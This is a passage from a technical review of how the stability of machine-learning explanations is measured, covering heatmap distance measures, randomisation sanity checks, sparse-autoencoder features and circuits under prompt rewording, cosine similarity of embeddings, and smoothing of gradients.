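This may explain why two papers seem to disagree about whether stability results carry over between models. Klein and colleagues found that the rankings mostly carry over from one model architecture to another, except those of Grad-CAM, its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a stability result belongs to one combination of model and method, and cites work on chest X-rays in which heatmaps were poorly reproducible across architectures. Both can be true, because methods can keep the same ranking while their stability changes. For example, if two methods have max-sensitivities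 of 0.2 and 0.3 on one model and 2 and 3 on another, their ranking is the same, but both are ten times less stable on the second model.

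## Tests of the distance measures themselves

The six stability measures in the LATEC benchmark rank the same explanation methods in different orders, and adding more measures would not show which one to believe. Researchers can instead test a measure on cases where they already know the answer. For example, as they add more noise to a heatmap, its measured distance from the original should grow.

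### Moving a highlight and adding noise

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) tests six candidate distances for comparing heatmaps from classifiers trained on slightly different sets of images: Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute differences, SSIM, Spearman's rho, Wasserstein distance and the Dice coefficient. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of pixels that two highlighted areas share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If both areas have k pixels, it equals top-k intersection.

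The spatial test moved a highlight from the left corner of a 32 by 32 image to the right corner in 100 steps. The distance from the starting image should grow along the way. The noise test added random noise of increasing strength to an image, 50 times at each level, and the distance should grow with the noise.

All six candidates passed both tests, so Fel and colleagues chose between them on other grounds. SSIM and Euclidean distance varied more in the noise test, Dice was unstable for small areas, and Wasserstein distance took a lot of computing time. They chose Spearman's rho, which earlier studies had used and which suits their view of an attribution as a ranking of features. They mention no drawback of the sum of absolute differences.

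The spatial test is easy to pass. Suppose the highlight is an 8-by-8-pixel square of 1s on a background of 0s. For Dice and rho, the table shows one minus the similarity.

| Columns moved | Euclidean | Dice | Spearman | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 4 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 1 | 1.07 | 8 |
| 24 | 11.3 | 1 | 1.07 | 24 |

None of the distances ever falls, but only Wasserstein distance is larger for a move of 24 columns than for a move of 8. The other three stop growing once the two squares no longer overlap. (A tolerance for near misses, as in LENS, would only delay that point.)

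Neither test compares noise with movement. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12.8, more than moving the square all the way across the image, although a viewer would still see the square in its old place. Spearman's rho has a worse problem with blank backgrounds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is invisible, but it puts the 960 tied background pixels in a random order. Rho falls to 0.42, giving a distance of 0.58, which is larger than the distance from moving the square by half its width.

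The higher variance of Euclidean distance may also be due to its units. On 1,024 pixels, the Euclidean distance produced by random noise typically varies by only about 2% between repetitions.

Fel and colleagues describe their final distance as one minus the absolute value of rho. Taken literally, this gives a completely reversed ranking a distance of 0, because its rho is −1. The loan explanation (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) would then count as identical to (0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60), in which the postcode is the main reason. Neither test would reveal this problem, because neither produces a strongly negative correlation. Adebayo and colleagues, whom Fel and colleagues cite in support, took the absolute values of the attributions before ranking them, which is a different operation.

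### Scrambling the model's weights

The randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues also provides cases with a known answer, since scrambling the model's weights should change the explanation. They compared the heatmaps from before and after scrambling using four similarity measures: Spearman's rho with the signs of the attributions, Spearman's rho without them, SSIM, and the Pearson correlation between histograms of the directions in which brightness changes in each heatmap.

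They concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. However, the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. For their ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were grouped with those of the two failing methods, and all three methods scored higher than the rest. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have looked about as insensitive to the weights as Guided Backpropagation.

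In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient for this model differed substantially from the gradient for the model trained on the correct labels. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input changed mainly in sign, and the outline of the object remained visible.

An example shows why signs matter so much for these two methods. If 80% of an image is black, the gradient multiplied by the input is zero on all those pixels, whatever the model. Two heatmaps made by replacing the gradient with independent sets of random numbers still have a rho of about 0.98 when pixels are ranked by absolute value, because the heatmaps agree on which pixels are black. When pixels are ranked by signed value, rho is zero on average. A near-perfect score can therefore come entirely from the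 image. Fel and colleagues suspect that the same multiplication inflated these methods' agreement scores in their experiments.

The outcome also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the right object and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random model.

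Researchers still use the check to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to heatmaps from a new image classifier and found higher similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the heatmaps show what the model uses. That inference is too strong, because noise also produces low similarity.

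### Why noise gets the best score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do poorly when researchers randomise the model's weights, but they clearly beat the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients in a test of faithfulness. For the faithfulness test, the researchers used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the model's output fell.

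Part of their answer is a short proof about SSIM. The first factor of the formula compares average brightness, which the proof holds fixed. The second is

(2cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

If the covariance (cov) cannot be negative, the numerator is smallest when the covariance is zero. The first factor is at most 1, so the lowest SSIM is no higher than

C₂ / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

This limit is about 0.009 when both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.0009, the usual value for heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1. An explanation made of independent random numbers has zero covariance with any other heatmap, so it gets this near-perfect result without using the model.

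The proof for Spearman's rho is shorter. Rho is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations, so if that covariance cannot be negative, the lowest possible rho is zero, which is also the average for unrelated rankings. Binder and colleagues also show that using squared Euclidean distance does not help. After each heatmap is rescaled so that its average squared value is 1, the average squared difference per pixel is largest when the covariance is zero. The maximum is 2 if the attributions average zero, and some gradient-based methods came close to 2 in their experiments.

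These results describe expected values. In a window of 49 pixels, two unrelated noise patterns typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, so individual windows will score above or below the theoretical value.

Without the assumption of non-negative covariance, a heatmap that reverses the original ranking would score −1, lower than noise. The assumption is plausible for unsigned heatmaps that tend to highlight the same object. It is less plausible for signed attributions, because new weights can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it. Even if the assumption fails, noise gives a similarity close to zero, which most users of the check would count as a pass.

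The ranks can have negative covariance even when the attributions have positive covariance, although Binder and colleagues state that one is non-negative exactly when the other is. In the earlier example about the film *Rashomon*, Pearson's r is 0.99 but Spearman's rho is −0.25. The theorem about rho still holds because its assumption is about the ranks themselves, but a user has to check the ranks as well as the attributions.

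### Why the largest change is not the best

The randomised model may also still have much in common with the original. The check randomises layers from the output downwards, so the lower layers keep their learned weights at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the whole network cannot respond to it either, whatever weights the upper layers have. A faithful explanation should then give the lake no importance before or after randomisation, which raises the similarity between the two explanations.

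Some networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the model's outputs for the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the original outputs. Because the model had changed only in part, an explanation that changed completely would misrepresent it.

Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. The paper's second theorem covers two equal-sized groups of units that feed into the same neuron, where every value in the first group is at least ten times every value in the second. If the new weights are random with an average of zero and the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group contributes more is at most about 3%.

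Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can show only whether randomisation affects the explanation at all, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, although the blurring test also has weaknesses. They acknowledge that it uses partly unrealistic images and that altering the regions differently would give different results.

### The same noise in a stability test

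In a stability test, low similarity is a bad result, so the same noise counts against a method. Suppose each heatmap is the sum of a fixed pattern, such as the outline of the object, and noise that changes whenever the weights or the input change. The pattern does not depend on the model, so the heatmap explains nothing. The expected Pearson correlation between two such heatmaps is the variance of the pattern divided by the total variance:

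| Variance of the noise relative to the pattern | Correlation | Randomisation check | Stability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | fails | perfect |
| 1 | 0.50 | unclear | poor |
| 9 | 0.10 | appears to pass | very poor |

The gradient gives the same result every time for the same model and input, so it is not random in this sense. But Binder and colleagues point out that in deep ReLU networks it changes so sharply with the input that its statistics resemble noise. This improves its score in the randomisation check but worsens it in a stability test.

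SSIM and Spearman's rho should give two unrelated heatmaps a low similarity, so the theorem does not show a defect in either as a measure of stability. It is a mistake to treat low similarity after randomisation as evidence of quality without knowing how similar the heatmaps would have been anyway.

Using the two tests together partly solves this. If a method's heatmaps correlate at 0.9 after a small input change but at 0.1 after the model's weights are randomised, the new weights had a clear effect. If the correlation is 0.1 in both cases, the randomisation test has not shown any effect beyond the method's usual variation.

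### Explanations that ignore the image

A stability score should also detect an explanation that never changes. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two trivial methods. Fake-CAM, from earlier work, returns the same heatmap for every image, with 0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else. CB-CAM, which the paper introduced, always highlights the centre.

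They compared these with seven real methods on 50 photographs, using 50 perturbed copies of each. The largest permitted perturbation was about the same as switching one pixel from white to black. Some perturbations were random, and others came from a search that lowered the model's score for the predicted class. The table shows the local Lipschitz score and local surrogate stability (LSS), the replacement that Xu-Darme and colleagues propose. Lower scores are better for both.

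| Method | Lipschitz, random | Lipschitz, search | LSS, random | LSS, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |
| CB-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The Lipschitz score puts both trivial methods first, as max-sensitivity would, because their explanations never change.

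LSS treats each explanation as a set of slopes and uses it to predict the model's output nearby. For an input x and a perturbed copy x′, it compares the two predictions at the midpoint and divides the gap by the distance between the inputs. With s and s′ for the explanations and g for the model's output, the gap simplifies to

| ½(s + s′) · (x′ − x) − (g(x′) − g(x)) |

The dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding the products. The gap is therefore the error in predicting the change in output from the average of the two explanations. It does not depend on the difference between s and s′.

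LSS can therefore miss a complete change in the explanation. In the earlier example with f = max(x₁, x₂), the step from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) flips the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The average of the two gradients, (0.5, 0.5), predicts a rise of 0.01, which matches the actual rise, so the gap is zero. The Lipschitz ratio for the same step is 71.

LSS is better described as a test of local faithfulness than of stability. Consistent with this, in the published results it ranks the seven real methods in the same order as an existing faithfulness score, which measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output at nearby inputs.

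Fake-CAM's poor LSS also depends on the size of its values. An explanation of all zeros predicts no change, so its score equals the model's rate of change. That rate was probably close to zero for random perturbations, because methods as different as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad all scored 0.00. If so, dividing every value in Fake-CAM by 1,000 would bring its score close to zero too, although the heatmap would look the same after rescaling.

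Trivial explanations can also get good faithfulness scores. One such score, average drop, measures how much confidence the model loses when only the pixels marked as important remain. Fake-CAM marks nearly the whole image as important, so it scored a perfect 0.00.

### Perfect and random explanations

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity at both ends of the scale.

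Their Perfect Explanation Test uses a decision tree, whose reasoning is fully visible. They trained it to predict a number from synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. The explanation weights each pixel the tree checks to make a prediction by how much that check reduces the mixture of outcomes. They expected a score of 0, and both measures gave 0.000.

In the Random Output Test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced both the explanation and the model's prediction with random numbers. They expected a score of 1, meaning a complete lack of stability, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They conclude that both measures are unreliable, because random explanations scored as almost perfectly stable.

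However, the formulas give no reason to expect a value of 1. Both measures are Euclidean distances with no upper limit. The random attributions had a standard deviation of 1, so two independent explanations of a 1,024-pixel image should be about 45 apart. Even with a single pixel, the average distance would be 1.13. The printed formulas therefore cannot produce a result of 0.011 if each explanation was a fresh set of random numbers.

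Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the restriction to nearby samples. They once describe this restriction as a limit on the change in the prediction, but their formulas limit the change in the input. Neither limit would make independent random explanations similar.

An unreported rescaling is a more likely cause. If the software divided each distance by the length of the input, and typical pixel values were around 128 on the scale from 0 to 255, the score would be √2 / 128, or 0.011, for any image size. This is a guess, but such a rescaling would also weaken the first test, because the divisor for an image of 128 by 128 pixels would be about 16,000, and even a large change in the tree's attributions could round to 0.000.

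Another problem with the Perfect Explanation Test is that a correct explanation need not be stable. If a small perturbation sends an image down a different branch of the tree, the tree uses different pixels and the explanation should change. A measure that always returns 0 would also pass the test.

The study does show that a sensitivity score near zero has no clear meaning without a reference point. Both measures remain in use. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, estimates them by adding random noise to each type of input separately, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies them to tables. Both papers treat lower values as a sign of greater robustness. Scoring random attributions of the same size with the same software would show what a bad score looks like.

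### What a pass leaves open

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that their tests can only rule measures out, since a measure that works in a simple case may still fail on a real model. Measures that pass the same tests can also lead to opposite conclusions, however realistic the test cases are. Euclidean distance and Spearman's rho each passed both tests by Fel and colleagues, but did so for the two loan explanations. Adding noise to a heatmap cannot show whether a smaller weight for income matters more to the applicant than a swap between the second and third reasons.

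An explanation can also pass several tests without being informative. For example, a program could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and return the resulting heatmap for every image. Nobody could learn anything about a prediction from this heatmap, but it would be perfectly stable under every distance measure because it does not depend on the image. It would also pass the randomisation check, because new weights would produce an unrelated heatmap.

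A more useful test would compare the measure with the judgments of people who read the explanations. For the loan letters, a researcher could collect pairs of explanations that applicants think give the same reasons and pairs that they think give different reasons. A suitable measure should assign larger distances to the second group of pairs.

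## Explanations of language models under rewording

LIME explains a text classifier by giving each word in the text a number. Researchers who study language models also use three other kinds of explanation:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of parts, only a few of which are active for any one text. The explanation is the list of active parts. Researchers call these parts features too, so "autoencoder features" keeps them apart from the words of the input.
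- A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour.
- A written explanation is a text in which a model gives reasons, for example for its own answer.

All three can change when someone rewords the prompt. The tests below of autoencoder features and circuits date from 2025 and 2026. They used open models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

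### Autoencoder features after a one-word change

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token (a word or part of a word) in short texts such as news headlines and film reviews. They used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, and measured overlap by top-k intersection, with k equal to the number of active features.

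In the milder test, another language model made 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, between 66% (Llama3-8B) and 73% (Gemma2-2B) of the active features stayed the same. The harsher test used a search for the token that changed the features most, and the overlap fell to roughly 20–30%.

Unrelated texts share more features than random sets would, probably partly because Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" to every text before recording the features. Two random sets of 100 features out of 131,000 would share less than 0.1%, which is therefore too low a chance level. Li and colleagues kept only unrelated pairs with an overlap below 30% (35% for Gemma2-2B), so the average for all unrelated pairs may be higher. With 30% as the chance level, an overlap of 69% after a synonym replacement becomes 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance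 and 1 is perfect agreement. After the search, a text shared about as many features with its original as with an unrelated text.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a synonym switched off any of the five most active features, and the success rate was 0.0% for every model. The roughly 30% of features that changed were therefore among the weaker ones, which top-k intersection counts as much as the strongest. A reader who looks only at the strongest features would probably call the explanation stable under synonyms. The search, by contrast, switched off about 90% of the features it targeted.

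Some of the changes the search found also alter the meaning. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", the search replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a programming term, and 24% of the features remained. The new headline no longer names a retailer, so some features should disappear. Li and colleagues assume that the number of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the change in meaning, but replacing a word with a synonym or with a programming term counts as one changed token either way.

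They also argue that the language model hardly changed. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could still recognise the broad topic or tone of the altered texts, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the autoencoder causes the instability, because the altered headline is still about business. The model's activity may have changed in ways that a classifier for one broad concept does not detect.

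### Circuits found again from different data

To find a circuit, researchers run the model on a prompt and on an altered copy that has a different correct answer. For each connection, they estimate how much the output would change if that connection carried its value from the altered copy. They average these estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure on three kinds of changed data. They resampled the original prompts 100 times with replacement, which repeats some prompts and leaves others out. They also generated new prompts of the same type, and reworded existing ones. They tested gpt2-small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year. Another, indirect object identification,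 was to finish sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to".

The table shows the average Jaccard index between the connections of two circuits.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
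| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, gpt2-small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The paper reports averages of 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80. The first two averages include a third task, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject, which had no reworded prompts. On the tasks that all three tests share, the gap between resampling and rewording is even larger.

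Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. A connection's effect does differ a lot between prompts. When they calculated it exactly for gpt2-small, its standard deviation was often about half its average, and the usual fast approximation made the relative spread even larger. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, however, the circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 16% for reworded prompts. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the data may also have differed in other ways.

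All of these scores are far above chance. The indirect-object circuit in gpt2-small has 20 of 32,491 possible connections, and two random circuits of that size would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.0003. Even if circuits could only include the 464 connections that appeared at least once in 330 circuits for the later-year task, the chance level would be about 0.02.

Circuits for different tasks can overlap much more than that. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found Jaccard indices of 0.24 to 0.49 between circuits for different grading tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but four of the five resampling scores above fall in that range.

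### How circuit size affects the Jaccard index

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. Part of the difference may come from circuit size. With the default settings, the indirect-object circuit has 20 connections in gpt2-small but only 7 in each Llama model. A Jaccard index of 0.67 between two 20-connection circuits means about four connections differ, while an index of 0.34 to 0.39 between two 7-connection circuits means three or four differ. About the same number of connections were therefore replaced in each model, but they made up a larger share of the Llama circuits.

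The Jaccard index is also low when one circuit is much larger than the other. On the same task, two ways of estimating the effects in Llama-3.2-1B gave circuits with 7 and 448 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.016. Since 0.016 is 7/448, the larger circuit contains every connection of the smaller one. A low index alone therefore doesn't show whether two methods selected different connections or only different numbers of them.

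Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. In their table of resampling results, only the gpt2-small circuit for the subject-verb task meets this threshold, with an index of 1.00, and it has a single connection. Replacing one connection in a 7-connection circuit would lower the index to 0.75, below the threshold, while a 20-connection circuit could have two replaced and still meet it (0.82).

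### Connections or components

Feldhus and colleagues also tested rewording directly, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The models rated from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence was (the CoLA dataset), how similar two sentences were in meaning (STS-B) or whether one sentence followed from another (MNLI). One version of the prompt reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". Another also renamed the labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:".

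The table gives the Jaccard index in percent for the 100 strongest connections. For comparison, the first column shows the overlap between circuits from two separate halves of the data.

| Model and task | Two halves: connections | Reworded: connections | Reworded: components | Labels renamed too: connections | Labels renamed too: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammar | 76 | 68 | 76 | 50 | 66 |
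| Qwen, similarity | 75 | 60 | 74 | 32 | 51 |
| Qwen, inference | 62 | 74 | 83 | 48 | 55 |
| Gemma, grammar | 35 | 56 | 63 | 34 | 56 |
| Gemma, similarity | 77 | 59 | 61 | 46 | 60 |
| Gemma, inference | 65 | 54 | 58 | 43 | 62 |

Random sets of connections would score at most 7%. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This holds on average (62% against 65%), but not for every task. It also doesn't rule out an effect of wording. The two halves contain different sentences, while the original and reworded prompts contain the same ones, so differences between sentences cannot explain the change after rewording.

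Renaming the labels lowers the overlap of connections by a further 11 to 28 points. For Gemma on the inference task, connection overlap falls from 54% to 43%, but component overlap rises from 58% to 62%, so whether the circuit becomes less similar to the original depends on the measure. Circuits can share components without sharing connections. For example, if one circuit connects A to B and C to D, and another connects A to D and C to B, they have identical components but no connection in common. Component overlap is enough for someone who wants to know which parts of the model to examine, but understanding how information moves through the model requires the connections.

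### Explanations in words

Two written explanations can give the same reason without sharing a word. Suppose a model explains a decision with "The bank refused the loan because the income is too low" and, when the prompt is reworded, with "Insufficient earnings led to this rejection". The Jaccard index of their words is 0. If the second explanation were "The bank refused the loan because the debt is too high", the index would be 0.64, even though the reason is different.

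Embedding similarity depends less on wording. A network trained for this purpose, called an encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the similarity is usually the cosine between the two embeddings. Another option is to ask a language model to judge how similar the texts are.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied all three measures to the same rewordings. The texts were prompts for grading tasks, not explanations, but the results show how widely the measures can differ. Word overlap was 0.38 and embedding similarity 0.93. Three language models acting as judges gave average scores of 79% (GPT-4o), 81% (Kimi-K2.5) and 84% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Human raters gave 76 out of 100 when asked whether two prompts required the same task.

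The figure of 0.93 is hard to interpret without the score for prompts that ask for different things. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) shows why. It compared answers from four models with reference summaries and found an embedding similarity of 99.1–99.5% but a word overlap below 8%. The paper takes this as a sign that the models are good at paraphrasing, but in its test of whether one text logically followed from the other, only 3.4–9.0% of the answers passed, far fewer than should pass if they were real paraphrases.

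Some encoders give high scores to almost any two texts because their embeddings all point in a similar direction. Suppose every embedding has a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Any two texts then have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, even if they are unrelated. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder. As with heatmaps, the average score for unrelated inputs can serve as the chance level.

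*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studied descriptions that language models write of features inside two other models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Paraphrases of the same description had an average embedding similarity of about 0.945, compared with about 0.85 for descriptions from different explainer models. Paraphrasing still changed the quality scores of individual descriptions, and some features overtook others in the ranking. An embedding similarity of 0.945 therefore does not guarantee that two descriptions explain a feature equally well.

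The choice of measure can also affect whether people or models seem more consistent. *EVADE* (2025) compared human and model explanations of why one sentence does or does not follow from another. For the same label, most models' explanations varied more in wording than human explanations did, but less in sentence structure and meaning.

A model acting as judge can be asked about what matters to the reader, such as whether two explanations give the same main reason, but its verdict depends on the form of the question. Feldhus and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers do not flatly contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but a researcher counting stable explanations could get a different total from each format. *Prompt Lottery* also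 found low consistency when judges received reworded versions of the same grading prompt.

Rewording a prompt may also change the model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave at least two different answers to paraphrases of the same question in 15–30% of cases. A stability test should treat these cases separately, as with images whose predicted class changes.

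Like feature attributions, written explanations can be consistent without being faithful. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) treats consistency and faithfulness as separate properties of these explanations.

### Cosine similarity of learned embeddings

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) warn that the cosine between learned embeddings can be arbitrary. They studied recommender systems that have an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film. These systems predict how much a user will like a film by multiplying the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

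Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Now multiply the films' first coordinate by 10 and divide the user's by 10:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| User | (3, 2) | (0.3, 2) |
| Prediction for film A | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction for film B | 1 | 1 |
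| Cosine between the films | 0 | 0.98 |

Measured by cosine similarity, the films went from unrelated to nearly identical, although every prediction stayed the same. Rescaling the second coordinate instead would give a cosine of −0.98.

Whether training determines the scaling depends on what it penalises. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of embeddings, rescaling does not change it, so both versions meet the training objective equally well. If it applies to the squared coordinates of the embeddings themselves, rescaling raises the total from 17 to 206 in the example, so the first version would meet the objective better. The cosine is then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best measure of similarity in meaning.

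They suggest training the model on cosine similarity directly, or comparing the predictions instead of the embeddings. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument to other reversible linear changes of a network's internal coordinates. These changes preserve the information but can change the cosine similarity.

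Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem disappears if training keeps every item's embedding at length 1. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. The argument is sound for most data, but its proof overlooks some exceptions, which are unlikely when there are many varied items. For example, at length 1, the two films have the embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has changed from 0 to 0.5.

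The warning applies less directly to the encoders that compare written explanations. These usually process both texts with the same network, so any rescaling affects both embeddings in the same way, and no second set of embeddings cancels it. In the example, multiplying both films' first coordinate by 10 raises their product from 0 to 99. An encoder trained to give particular similarity scores could not rescale its embeddings this way without changing those scores. For written explanations, a high score between unrelated texts is probably the more common problem.

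## What is done with a method that proves unstable

When an explanation changes sharply after a small input change, the first step is to find out whether the method is noisy, as LIME is, or the model really treats the two inputs differently.

Rerunning the method on the unchanged input shows how much its explanations vary through randomness alone. If that noise is enough to explain the jump, averaging several runs helps, because it divides the random part of an attribution by the square root of the number of runs. Four runs halve it, and 100 runs cut it to a tenth. If the jump remains after averaging, or if the method gives the same result every time, as the gradient does, the cause is in the model or in how the method queries it, and more runs will not remove the jump.

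### When a stable explanation would be wrong

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants under 25 only on their time in the job and everyone else only on their existing debt. Two applicants are identical except that one turned 25 yesterday and the other turns 25 tomorrow. Leaving age aside, the faithful explanations, written as (weight on time in job, weight on debt), are (0, 1) for the older applicant and (1, 0) for the younger. A method that returns (0.5, 0.5) for both is perfectly stable, but each of its explanations is a Euclidean distance of 0.71 from the correct one.

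The same trade-off between stability and accuracy applies to any model. If the correct explanations of two inputs are a distance D apart and the reported ones are only s apart, the errors in the reported explanations add up to at least D − s. This follows from the triangle inequality, so it holds for Euclidean distance and any other measure that satisfies the inequality. Anyone who wants s to be smaller than D has to accept errors or change the model.

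The argument assumes that each input has one correct explanation, but the earlier comparison of the gradient with SHAP showed that the correct explanation depends on the question. The best defence of smoothing is that someone who asks about larger changes than the gradient describes may need different numbers.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad, as mentioned earlier, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, soften the network instead. They showed that an almost invisible change to an image can give its heatmap a pattern chosen in advance while the model's output stays nearly the same. They traced the problem to sharp curvature, which also appears in the Hessian bound discussed earlier. Their remedy replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve:

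t · ln(1 + e^(z/t))

The temperature t controls how much the curve rounds off the kink. The original network can still make the predictions, so smoothing need not reduce accuracy.

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) shows the effect. Softening the one kink in its network form, x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), gives

t · ln(e^(x₁/t) + e^(x₂/t))

The gradient of the softened function gives x₁ a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−(x₁ − x₂)/t)) and x₂ the rest. At a temperature of t = 0.1, the explanation is (0.525, 0.475) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.475, 0.525) at (1.00, 1.01). It moves by 0.07 between these inputs, compared with 1.41 for the original gradient.

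The price is that the explanation now credits both features almost equally, although a tiny change in x₂ has no effect at the first input. At both inputs the softened gradient is 0.67 away from the original one. The two errors add up to 1.34, exactly the minimum of D − s. The temperature decides where this blurring stops:

| Temperature | Credit for x₁ at (1.00, 0.99) | Movement over the step | Credit for x₁ at (1.00, 0.50) |
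|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

A temperature of 0.1 splits the credit between x₁ and x₂ only when their values are close. A temperature of 1 gives the most stable explanation, but it also gives x₂ 38% of the credit when x₁ is twice as large.

For larger input changes, the softened gradient can be more faithful. Starting from (1.00, 0.99), raising x₂ by 0.2 raises the output by 0.19. The original gradient predicts no change, while the softened one predicts a rise of 0.095. Lowering x₂ by 0.2 leaves the output unchanged, as the original gradient predicts, but the softened one predicts a fall of 0.095. The mean squared error over the two changes is 0.018 for the original gradient and 0.009 for the softened one. Yeh and colleagues also found that moderate smoothing can reduce both an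 explanation's sensitivity and its error on their faithfulness measure.

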